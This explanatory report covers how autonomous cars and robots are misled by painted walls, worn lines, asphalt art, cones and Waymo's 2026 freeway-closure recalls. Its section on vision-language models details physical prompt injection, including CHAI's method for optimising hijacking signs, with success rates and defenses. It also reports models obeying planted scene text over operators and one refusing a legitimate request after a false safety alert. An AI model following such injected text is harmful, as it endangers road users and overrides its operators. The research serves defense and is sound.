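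The Tesla owner Kyle Paul repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. A 2022 Model Y failed, but a Cybertruck stopped every time. Carscoops pointed to the hardware, since the Model Y had Tesla's third-generation computer and the Cybertruck its fourth. Tesla Oracle emphasized the software, which was version 12 in the Model Y and version 13 in the Cybertruck. Both differed between the vehicles, so the test can't separate their effects. Paul didn't try the mannequin or the rain.

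The Cybertruck's result shows that a car can detect a painted wall without lidar. A picture on a wall matches the real view from only one distance. As the car approaches, the wall's edges become easier to see, and everything in the picture grows at the same rate, whereas on a real road nearby objects grow faster than distant ones. Newer software may have learned to use such cues. These March 2025 tests involved only a handful of cars, so they can't establish how reliably any version detects a painted wall.

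### Worn, missing and leftover lines

Ordinary road maintenance probably affects more cars than stickers do. In a field study published in March 2025, Minnesota's transportation department tested four vehicles with various driver assistance functions, as well as separate camera systems. The cameras detected most markings adequately. At night they did better with longer stripes and shorter gaps, or with a black stripe after each white one. In the four vehicles, lane tracking either worked or failed, with no evidence that line width, contrast pattern or gap length made a difference.

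The vehicles did sometimes lose track of poor-quality lines, and they often drifted sideways at turn lanes and highway ramps that had no dotted line across the opening. They may drift because lane centering keeps a vehicle midway between the lines, and the midpoint moves when the right-hand line curves away along an exit ramp. A dotted line across the opening keeps the midpoint in place.

MnDOT's researchers recommended adding these dotted extensions and lengthening the standard stripe from 10 to 12.5 feet. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) also recommends dotted extensions and uniform contrast for automated vehicles. *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision* (2020), from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, covers trials of line width, spacing, contrast, exit ramps and wet roads at night. It notes that automated steering also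 uses kerbs and road shoulders, which may help a car where the paint is poor.

The software may also follow old lines that no longer apply. Grinding off paint can leave a scar that differs in brightness or texture from the surrounding road and can look like a line in low sun or rain. Road crews leave many of these scars when they shift lanes during roadworks. In a presentation, Wisconsin's transportation department (WisDOT) recommends removing unneeded markings completely but acknowledges that the scars remain a challenge.

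Deegan and Jenkin (2026) write in *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving* that markings suited to people may also fail machines in poor light or bad weather, or when they reflect headlights too strongly. They want new requirements for shape, colour, contrast and reflectivity added to the existing ones for human drivers.

Ponnuru, Das and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Empirical Analysis on Machine Vision Recognition of Green Bike Lanes* that machine vision is more likely to recognize green bike lanes than unpainted ones. They drove a car with a front camera past both kinds in dry weather by day and night, and in rain, fog and snow. But they relied heavily on measures of image quality and contrast, and a clearer image does not prove that a car will stay out of the lane. Solid green is also much simpler than a mural, so the result may not apply to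 murals.

### Murals and coloured crosswalks

No published study appears to have tested a mural or a coloured crosswalk on driving software. The closest, *Understanding the Risks of Asphalt Art on the Reliability of Surveillance Perception* (Ma, Enan and colleagues, 2025), concerns a fixed camera above an intersection at Clemson University in South Carolina. The team digitally inserted nine designs from real streets into images of the crosswalks, behind the pedestrians, and measured recall, the share of pedestrians that a YOLOv7 detector found.

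| Crosswalk | Recall |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% |
| White stripes on plain colour (two designs) | 100% |
| White stripes on a pattern (two designs) | 95% and 99% |
| Freeform art (two designs) | 71% and 92% |
| Animals (three designs) | 70%, 83% and 88% |

Plain colour did not impair detection, but some busy designs caused the detector to miss almost a third of the pedestrians. None of the nine designs caused many false detections. The team also tried to create art that would disrupt detection. Adding computed noise had no effect with a plain design and slightly improved detection with a complex one. The team also used ChatGPT, by trial and error, to develop a picture of fish meant to resemble human shapes. With this picture, recall fell to 52 percent, and more than half of the detections at a fixed confidence threshold were false.

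The figures probably exaggerate the risk to a product. The team trained the detector on only 360 images, all taken with the same camera and showing ordinary crosswalks, and tested it on 77. A detector trained on images of many streets should handle unfamiliar paint better. The inserted art also lacked real shadows, reflections and wear.

A car's camera also views pedestrians from a lower angle. From above, most of a pedestrian's body appears against the painted surface. From a car on a level road, anything higher than the camera appears above the horizon, so the paint can surround only an adult's legs and lower body. Small children are more exposed because their whole body may appear against the road.

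A mural with long, straight, bright edges could also mislead lane detection by supplying a false line. This is most likely at intersections, which often have no real lane lines. Tencent's stickers worked at an intersection, while drawn lines 12 metres long rarely moved OpenPilot on a marked road. This is only an inference from other markings, and a few drives over existing murals with lane centering switched on would provide much better evidence.

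### The dispute over street art

On 1 July 2025, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy asked state governors to keep intersections and crosswalks free of political messages, artwork and other distractions. The request was part of SAFE ROADS, a programme for busy non-freeway roads. Its goals include making these roads easier for both people and automated vehicles to navigate, according to USDOT's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy to Governors* (2025), but the announcement contains no evidence that art affects machines.

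Texas went further with TxDOT's letter of 8 October 2025, *Compliance with Pavement Marking Standards on Public Roads in Texas*, which bans murals and decorative crosswalks unless they directly serve traffic control or safety. It warns that non-standard markings may "impair the effectiveness of both human and automated vehicle navigation". Cities had 30 days to remove them or risk losing state or federal funding, though they could apply for exceptions. The letter cites no vehicle tests either. Texas's traffic manual treats its provisions for automated vehicles as optional guidance, so they are an odd basis for compulsory removal.

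The argument about machines predates these letters. In 2022, Planetizen's *Study* reported that advocates believed a draft of the federal manual on road markings warned against colourful crosswalks partly because automated vehicles struggled to recognize them. NACTO (2024), an association of city transport officials, had asked the federal government to drop the manual's new section on automated vehicles and explicitly allow asphalt art. According to Ma, Enan and colleagues, the final edition permits decorative treatments that do not interfere with official markings or reduce a crosswalk's contrast.

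Evidence that art distracts human drivers is also thin. The Advocate reported that federal highway officials warned in 2013 that crosswalk art might weaken the contrast of white lines, but admitted they had no direct research showing that rainbow crosswalks cause crashes. In February 2026, Duffy (2026) wrote to governors that the states had identified almost 4,300 road segments and intersections for improvement. A few states had issued guidance on distractions, but the letter again contains no data on art or machines.

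Opponents, including Streetsblog USA in *Removing 'Rainbow Crosswalks' Won't Make America's Arterials Safer*, cite Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Asphalt Art Safety Study* (2022), in which crashes involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users fell by 50 percent after cities painted the street. The study selected 17 of the 150 locations it considered, mainly because they had usable crash records and known installation dates. Bloomberg Philanthropies also funds asphalt art.

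| Crashes at the 17 sites | Number before | Number after | Average of site rates | All sites pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 233 | 157 | −17% | −1% |
| With injuries | 60 | 28 | −37% | −32% |
| With vulnerable road users | 13 | 6 | −50% | −32% |

The "before" periods were longer, so only the percentages are comparable. Averaging the site rates gives a quiet crossing the same weight as a busy one, while pooling divides all the crashes by all the months. The pooled rate of total crashes hardly fell, because a busy Atlanta intersection, where traffic had also grown, had more crashes after the art appeared.

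The 50 percent figure depends heavily on one intersection in Brooklyn, where crashes involving vulnerable road users fell from six to one. The city had also restricted turns there and closed one arm of the intersection. Without that intersection, the average of site rates falls by only about 8 percent. According to the study, its results do not prove causation. Its video observations at five other sites are somewhat more encouraging. At those sites, 25 percent fewer crossings involved a conflict with a driver, and 27 percent more drivers yielded immediately.

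All of these results concern human drivers, so they can't confirm or refute Texas's claim about machines. A painted crosswalk could make people more careful and still confuse a detector. The Clemson results give some reason to test complex designs, but they don't support removing plain colour on the ground that machines can't cope with it. The Minnesota trial had already found that worn lines and missing dotted extensions caused lane-keeping errors in real vehicles, but Texas did not ask cities to fix either in its letter.

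## Written words that vision-language models obey

Paint and stickers mislead older detectors by changing the shapes and colours in an image. A vision-language model can also read what a sign says, which helps it handle unusual detours or handwritten warnings that engineers never put in the training data. This ability also means that words in a scene can change what the machine does, no matter who wrote them.

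### One network for pictures and commands

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model as a single function:

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here I is the camera image and p is the operator's typed instruction. The vision encoder f_v and the tokenizer f_t turn both into lists of numbers in a shared space, and the language model f_l combines the lists to produce the answer y. Nothing in the formula identifies who wrote which words. If the operator asks for a safe landing place and a banner on a roof has text recommending that roof, the model has to infer from context whose words to follow.

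*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) separates the channel that carries the task from the channel that carries observations, including text in the scene, but the same language model reads both. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for hiding an instruction in material that a model was only supposed to examine. A better camera does not help, because the model has already read the words correctly. According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot must determine both what a text means and what that text is permitted to change.

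Written words can mislead a model even when they aren't instructions. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, may classify an object as whatever is handwritten on a label attached to it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which such labels cut accuracy by an average of 26 percent.

Computed patterns rely on features that people do not notice and often fail on other models, but words work on any model that can read. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested both on image-editing software. Faint noise computed on Qwen2.5-VL made that model follow the attacker's misleading goals in 94 percent of cases, but it worked on GPT-4o in at most about 1 percent. Plain text in the corner of the image diverted GPT-4o in 29 percent of cases when it used the most effective wording. Passers-by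 can also read the words, which makes the attack easier to notice.

### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is the best-known attack of this kind. Burbano and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025, and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) brought it to a wider audience in January. The attack is black-box, though it assumes the attacker can query the target model and knows the operator's instruction.

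The method looks for the sign π that succeeds in as many of n example images as possible:

maximize over π: Σ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

The function g inserts the sign into image Iᵢ, yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants, and the bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer. There is no gradient to follow, and English alone has too many phrases to test them all, so the search has two stages.

In the first stage, a separate language model generates short phrases. The software adds each phrase to the images in plain, high-contrast lettering, queries the target, and returns the result to the language model, which generates another. This produces a list of about ten candidate phrases. In the second stage, the software samples combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps those that perform best, and samples more heavily from similar combinations in the next round.

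The wording matters more than the colours. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimized colours but poorly chosen words succeeded in 6 percent of cases, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in about 26 percent. Optimizing both raised the rate to 73 percent.

### Drones, a driving program and a small vehicle

Burbano and colleagues tested four settings. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the second, DriveLM, a research driving program, answered a series of questions about street photographs and then chose an action. In the third, CloudTrack, a tracking program for drones, had to find a particular police car. In the fourth, the researchers printed the signs on paper and tested a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way.

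The table shows the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's answer. In the first three settings, the cases are images that the method had not used to design the sign.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Police-car tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
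| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small vehicle, sign to the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The sign has a large effect on GPT-4o in every task. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present, so its success rates overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL's rate of giving that answer by 18 percentage points, but the rates with and without the sign are each uncertain by about 15 points.

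The tracking result also differs in kind from the others because the sign gave no command. It falsely labeled a civilian car to match the description the drone was searching for.

An earlier method, SceneTAP, has a model choose the words and their position for one image at a time, without a search. On the images used to design the signs, it succeeded with GPT-4o in 6 percent of landing cases and 77 percent of tracking cases, compared with 73 and 92 percent for CHAI. Burbano and colleagues also computed a conventional adversarial patch for the landing task. It worked in 10 percent of cases when it covered 5.5 percent of the image and in 40 percent when it covered 64 percent. These results are only loosely comparable with CHAI's because the patch was tested on a different model, LLaVA.

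In the small-vehicle test, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned that driving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think doing so was safe.

Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English each made DriveLM choose the attacker's turn, but the paper gives only one example of each and no success rates. In simulated rain, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o stayed at 72 percent in the landing task and fell from 91 to 80 percent in the tracking task. The rates against InternVL rose by about ten points in the rain, which suggests that much of the variation is chance. The small vehicle was tested in both good and poor light, but the published rates combine the two.

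Most of these results are for individual frames. The exception is a drone simulation in which the model's answers steered the aircraft. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When a sign was present, it went to a roof covered in debris in 92 percent of runs.

An attacker who puts up a poster is unlikely to know what instruction the operator has given the model. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, designed an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. They chose wording in advance that worked across many possible questions, and placed it where a model was likely to attend. They report success rates of 70 to 98 percent in simulation across ten models and above 80 percent with a camera on a real ground vehicle.

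### Whether newer models resist

The follow-up studies do not show a steady decline in this weakness, although developers could have fixed it since the CHAI tests, as GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, printed misleading notes, placed them in indoor scenes, photographed them through Meta smart glasses, and gave the photographs to 12 models. Larger models in the same family did worse. At one metre, the notes misled the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL in 29 percent of cases and the 235-billion-parameter version in 67 percent. Anthropic's Claude models were among the more resistant. Distance mattered more than light. The rate for the larger Qwen model fell from 67 percent at one metre to 29 percent at 2.5 metres, but only from 55 percent in bright rooms to 48 percent in dim ones. These distances are very short for a car, although road signs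 also have much larger letters.

Averaged over Li and colleagues' six tasks, the notes' success rate fell from 52 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 36 percent against the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The rate fell from 88 percent to zero for notes that concealed a hazard such as stairs, but rose from 23 to 54 percent for notes that gave a false exit direction.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran 5,670 trials in which a model received a photograph of a table and planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Each photograph included a printed note. The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes presented as system, operator or safety messages worked best, succeeding in 57 to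 80 percent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini.

The models had to explain their plans, so Samarakoon and colleagues could split each success rate into two factors:

success ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note at a rate of 0.351 and, when it did, complied at a rate of 0.767, for an overall rate of about 27 percent. Gemini mentioned the note more often (0.521) but complied less often (0.564), for an overall rate of about 29 percent. Qwen was low on both, at 0.242 and 0.207. A model can therefore look safe because it rarely notices text, and an upgrade that improves its reading could remove that protection.

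Chang and colleagues found that, on image-editing tasks, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text in their basic test, but it also followed only 4 percent of the legitimate warnings. GPT-4o followed 8 percent of the misleading text and 65 percent of the warnings. A car that responded to text as GPT-5 did would be hard to hijack with a poster, but it would also usually ignore a "road closed" sign.

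The rankings also differ between studies. Qwen3-VL was the most robust model in the sorting-table test but among the most vulnerable in the glasses test. The versions, tasks and notes all differed, and any of these could be the reason. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, likewise conclude that vulnerability varies too much between models for one defense to suit them all. The newest models tested are at least a generation behind the best available in late 2026, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

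Scene text can disrupt a robot even if its model does not follow the text. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns text that makes the model reason for longer, which delays the robot.

### Notices and advertisements with no attacker

The best measurement of ordinary text's effect comes from Samarakoon and colleagues' sorting table, and the result is reassuring. A friendly greeting never changed the plan in the way an attacker would want, and neither did generic workshop labels, in 1,350 trials across the three models. The trials were not fully independent, because the researchers repeated each of 135 combinations ten times with the models' randomness turned down. If each combination counts as one trial, a true error rate of about 2 percent would still fit the result.

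Labels are an easier case than notices because they do not give instructions. A plain notice forbidding the use of the correct basket succeeded in 67 percent of trials on average. Samarakoon and colleagues classed it as an attack, but a coworker might leave the same notice because the basket was broken, in which case the robot should comply. The model cannot distinguish the two cases from the notice alone.

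Chang and colleagues give two examples with innocent-looking text. They edited a roadside advertisement containing a turn direction into a street photograph and told the driving model to go straight ahead, but it selected a turn. In a test with a real robot arm, a phrase in a nearby artwork made GPT-4o raise a false safety alert and refuse a legitimate request. The same systems also failed to act on text they should have followed. The driving model went ahead past a "Road Closed" sign, and the arm's model ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint. These are single demonstrations, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often. No one appears to have counted the errors caused by slogans, shop signs and bus advertisements on a real street.

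### Removing the words, or judging them

Hiding all text from the model is the most effective defense but the least practical on a road. Samarakoon and colleagues used text-recognition software to find and paint over the words in each image, after which no attack succeeded. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate from 29.4 to 0.3 percent with Gemini, but only from 27.0 to 6.7 percent with GPT-4o. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query lowered the rates to 2.9 and 4.1 percent, respectively. None of these measures harmed the task, which was sorting fruit, because it requires no reading.

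Driving requires reading. In their conference slides for *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) ask how a machine should decide which signs are legitimate, a problem that handheld stop signs also pose for older detectors. In an image-editing test by Chang and colleagues, a filter blocked every misleading instruction but also every helpful one.

Selective filters are meant to keep the useful text. Li and colleagues had a language model score each piece of text for how much it resembled a malicious instruction, then blurred anything above a threshold. With the larger Qwen3-VL model, this cut the success rate of false exit directions from 100 to about 12 percent. They acknowledge that blurring too much could remove useful information.

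Chang and colleagues split the work among three queries. The first lists all the text and symbols in the scene, the second decides whether they are a legitimate constraint or a distraction, and the third makes the plan. In the image-editing tests with GPT-4o, misleading text succeeded in less than 6 percent of cases, while the model followed more than 80 percent of helpful text. One weakness is that the first query copies the attacker's words into the text that the second query reads. The delay is also a problem. If each query took one second, a car at 35 mph would travel 47 metres, more than its normal stopping distance, before it had a plan.

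### Machines that advise and machines that move

The danger depends on how the model's answer is used. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) distinguishes models that only explain a scene from vision-language-action (VLA) models, which also choose the vehicle's movements. Smart glasses only inform the wearer and don't control machinery, but a blind person who asks about stairs may act on the answer at once.

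Waymo describes the output of its robotaxis' vision-language model as "hints" and considers such models too slow for real-time control, but the hints can still change the route. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane, the model can prompt the car to turn around. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the model's text output feeding the decoder that produces driving actions. The separate validation layer should reject a path into pedestrians, whatever is written on a sign. It would be less likely to reject an unnecessary detour, which can be legal and free of collisions.

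Some Chinese manufacturers give the model more direct control. Li Auto released its VLA driver model in August 2025, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). An update that began reaching customers' cars in January 2026 refined the model's steering and speed control, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches*. SMM's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* describes a design in which the language model outputs "action tokens" and a second model turns them into a path. A driver must supervise these cars. XPeng plans to deliver its own VLA system worldwide in 2027, with Volkswagen as its first partner in China, according to AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng and Volkswagen partner for VLA 2.0 autonomous driving system debut*. AutoTechInsight's *DeepRoute.ai launches DeepRoute IO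 2.0 with advanced VLA model for smart driving* reports that the supplier DeepRoute.ai is working with five carmakers on another VLA system.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors add risk by relying on single end-to-end systems, because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but it fits the CHAI results, in which the system acted on the model's answer without any check. No one seems to have published a test of misleading text on a Waymo, Li Auto or XPeng vehicle. These companies train their models specifically for driving, and a model that has seen millions of billboards may have learned to ignore them.

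Most evidence that vision-language models directly control robots and drones comes from research. In *AgentRob* (2026), a vision-language model sends movement commands to two commercial Unitree robots, one four-legged and one humanoid. The landing and tracking programs in CHAI are also research software, although Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial drone controllers let owners install an off-the-shelf model to fly the aircraft.

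## Cones, barriers and closed roads

Traffic cones are bright and carry no written instructions, so detecting one is usually easier than working out what it means. Drivers steer around a single cone beside a pothole, but a row of the same cones closes a lane, and a cone that a road crew forgot to collect means nothing. A perception system can therefore detect every cone correctly while the planner is still wrong about where the car may go.

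Road crews often leave gaps between cones wide enough for a car. A planner that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find a clear path through such a gap. To keep the car out of the closed area, the software has to join the cones into a line, as lane detection joins painted dashes, and treat the road behind that line as closed, even if it is empty.

### When to stop for a cone

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that some cones close the road. Let E be the harm of driving into a closed road and S the harm of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when pE is greater than (1 − p)S, which can be rewritten as:

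p > S / (S + E)

If entering a work site is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the closure is real, is above 1 percent. On a city street, this rule lets anyone who can raise p above 1 percent stop the car, and a single cone may be enough. With a threshold of 20 percent, the car would ignore some of these pranks, but it would also drive into a real closure if bad light or an odd layout had left p at 15 percent.

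The numbers are invented, but the best threshold depends on the road. A needless stop in a freeway lane can cause a rear-end collision, so S is larger there, which is a good reason for a planner to require more evidence before it brakes. Requiring more evidence also makes the planner more likely to miss a closure on the fastest roads.

Better evidence makes the choice easier, because the exact threshold would hardly matter if real closures always produced a p close to 1 and pranks a p close to 0. A car can also slow down instead of stopping. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 15 metres from 30 mph, so slowing at the first doubtful cone gives the software time to collect more images. On a freeway, however, even slowing down carries some risk of a rear-end collision.

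### The San Francisco cone protests

In 2023, an anonymous activist group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars in San Francisco. The group objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. Its protest began before a state commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo carry passengers at all hours. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people running into a busy street, putting a cone on a car and checking that nobody was inside. The car's side lights flashed orange and it did not move.

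A car stopped this way would stay there until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times over a few months. KQED mentions no injuries from the protests. The cars had no passengers, so the danger was mainly to other people on the road. A stationary car can cause a collision or delay an ambulance.

Neither Cruise nor Waymo answered questions about why a cone on the hood disables their cars, but several explanations are plausible. A planner normally keeps a minimum distance from every detected object. A cone on the hood stays within that distance wherever the car goes, so the planner may find no acceptable path. The cone may also block part of a sensor's view, or the software may treat an object touching the car as a sign of a collision. Stopping is reasonable in all of these cases, so engineers can't simply remove that response.

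Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, had studied similar behaviour using open-source data. Wan found that ordinary objects could make driving software halt abruptly, swerve or stop in the middle of the road, partly because developers program it to be overly conservative. The findings suggest that the cone on the hood is one case of a wider problem, though they were not specific to Cruise or Waymo.

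Putting a cone on a driverless car is what security researchers call a denial-of-service attack, one that only prevents a system from working. It is much easier than hiding a stop sign from a production car, because it requires no knowledge of the perception model. The car stays stopped for as long as the cone is in place. Even if remote staff recognized the prank, someone would have to lift the cone off, because it could fall into traffic if the car drove away.

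The same fleets that stopped for things they could have ignored also kept driving when they should have stopped. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars interfered with rescue operations. Some cars blocked firehouse driveways or did not move for first responders, while others drove through yellow emergency tape or ran over fire hoses.

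### Blockades by residents

Residents have reportedly used similar methods to keep robotaxis off their streets. According to these reports, one resident blocked them with a cone and a notice in October 2025, and a children-at-play sign trapped eight cars on an Atlanta street in May 2026. Both accounts should be treated with caution, and neither is good evidence of how long a blockade can last or whom it puts at risk.

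A cone in the road, unlike one on the hood, leaves the car able to turn around. It also looks more like a real road closure, and a notice beside it may strengthen that impression. Unlike a barrier, a children-at-play sign only means that drivers should take care. If such a sign did trap the cars, the planner may have treated it as an obstacle regardless of what was printed on it, and a dustbin might have had the same effect.

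The number of robotaxis in a blockaded street is weak evidence of how well the blockade worked, because robotaxis sometimes gather without one. KQED reported that dozens of them once clogged a residential cul-de-sac in San Francisco with no cones involved.

### Twenty-four entries into closed freeways

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed parts of freeways at least 24 times. The first 13 led to a recall in June. Waymo gave its own account of the causes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), since manufacturers write these reports for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The other 11 led to a second recall in November, covered in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

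| Dates in 2026 | What the cars drove past | Entries | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Ramp closure signs in Phoenix | 6 | Signs not recognized |
| 18 May | Cones beside a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Wrong priority given to other hazards, work zone not recognized, or both |
| 1 October to 6 November | Freeway lane closures | 8 | Closed lanes improperly recognized and not avoided |
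| 9 November | Cones closing freeway lanes for construction | 3 | Same as above |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and the November recall 4,488. These figures count the cars that had the faulty software, few of which entered a closure. If a different car made each of the first 13 entries, about one recalled car in 300 was involved.

At least 15 of the 24 entries happened on just three days. Robotaxis share their software, so a layout that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers may also misread a badly marked closure but not all in the same way. A single confusing work site can therefore produce several entries in one night unless someone notices quickly and redirects the fleet.

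Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The federal report on the spring entries mentions none but does not explicitly rule them out. Even 24 entries without an injury would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an injury risk of up to about 12 percent per entry, if the entries were independent. They were clustered, which makes the evidence weaker.

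Passengers and any workers on foot were at risk. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a video about a Bay Area couple who said their robotaxi had sped through a construction zone with police following. At freeway speed, the car cannot stop in time if a worker steps out from behind a truck 50 metres ahead.

### Missed signs and misread cones

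In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognizing them. This is the clearest failure of perception in the recall reports, although "did not recognize" could mean either that the software missed the signs or that it detected them without understanding that they closed the ramp. Road authorities had planned these closures, so a map updated with them could have kept the cars off the ramps even if the cameras had missed every sign.

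Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. In May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. According to NHTSA's report, the software may have failed to recognize the work zone, been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The report does not give the number of cars affected by each problem.

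The second possible cause is a planning error, if the cars did recognize the work zone. A closed lane has hardly any traffic, so a planner designed mainly to avoid other vehicles may rate it as the safest space on the road. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. His account fits a car trying to get out of a crowded merge, but a passenger can't see what the software detected.

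Driving through a gap in the cones also suggests that the cars detected at least some of them, since a car that missed them all would have been more likely to hit one. The detector may therefore have worked correctly, in which case the error was in treating the cones as separate objects or in ranking the closure below another hazard. Waymo's validation layer, which checks paths against physical limits and traffic law, evidently did not prevent the entries either. A path into an empty lane can pass a collision check, and the layer could reject it on legal grounds only if it had information that the lane was closed.

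Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new version. The update was meant to recognize work zones better and give them higher priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be inside a work zone, which would reduce the danger if the first two changes failed. Waymo separately changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one.

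### The November ban

The error was still happening regularly after every car had received the June update. Waymo recorded 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. These counts do not show whether the rate per mile improved, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring.

The autumn entries also involved Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, while the June recall had covered only the fifth. Wilkins quotes the stated cause as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but links to the federal recall report. The wording again combines a perception error with a planning error. Waymo also described cars that entered a closed lane and kept driving in it, according to Claims Journal. This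 is a further failure, because a car that misses the start of a closure should still be able to detect it from the cones, machinery and lack of traffic.

On 6 November, Waymo released an update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. On 11 November, the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

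Rivers reported that DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two recent incidents that the department cited. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The other involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

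The date of the first incident is unclear. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries on Highway 101 to 5 November, while the recall documents list three entries on 9 November. These may be separate events, since entries on 5 November would belong to the earlier group of eight, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also argues that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That comparison is relevant to the overall safety of robotaxis, but an average over millions of ordinary miles gives little information about a rare situation in which the software is known to fail. The DMV's better argument is that the entries continued after repeated repairs. If the regulator waited for a collision before acting, road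 workers would be at risk if the next update also failed.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall over closed lanes. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways as a temporary one.

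### Police officers as barriers

In the Highway 280 incident, police closed the road without cones or signs, using a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Police do this to clear debris or slow traffic before it reaches an accident. A Waymo tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

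Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls also being confused by a first traffic break, but staying behind the patrol car because its driver clearly did not want to be passed. The robotaxi presumably detected the patrol cars, since it steered around them, but did not infer that their movements closed the whole road. A planner that treats patrol cars as slow vehicles will try to pass them, as it would a tractor.

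Waymo's second November recall, filed on the same day, concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. These accounts suggest that the car set off because it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

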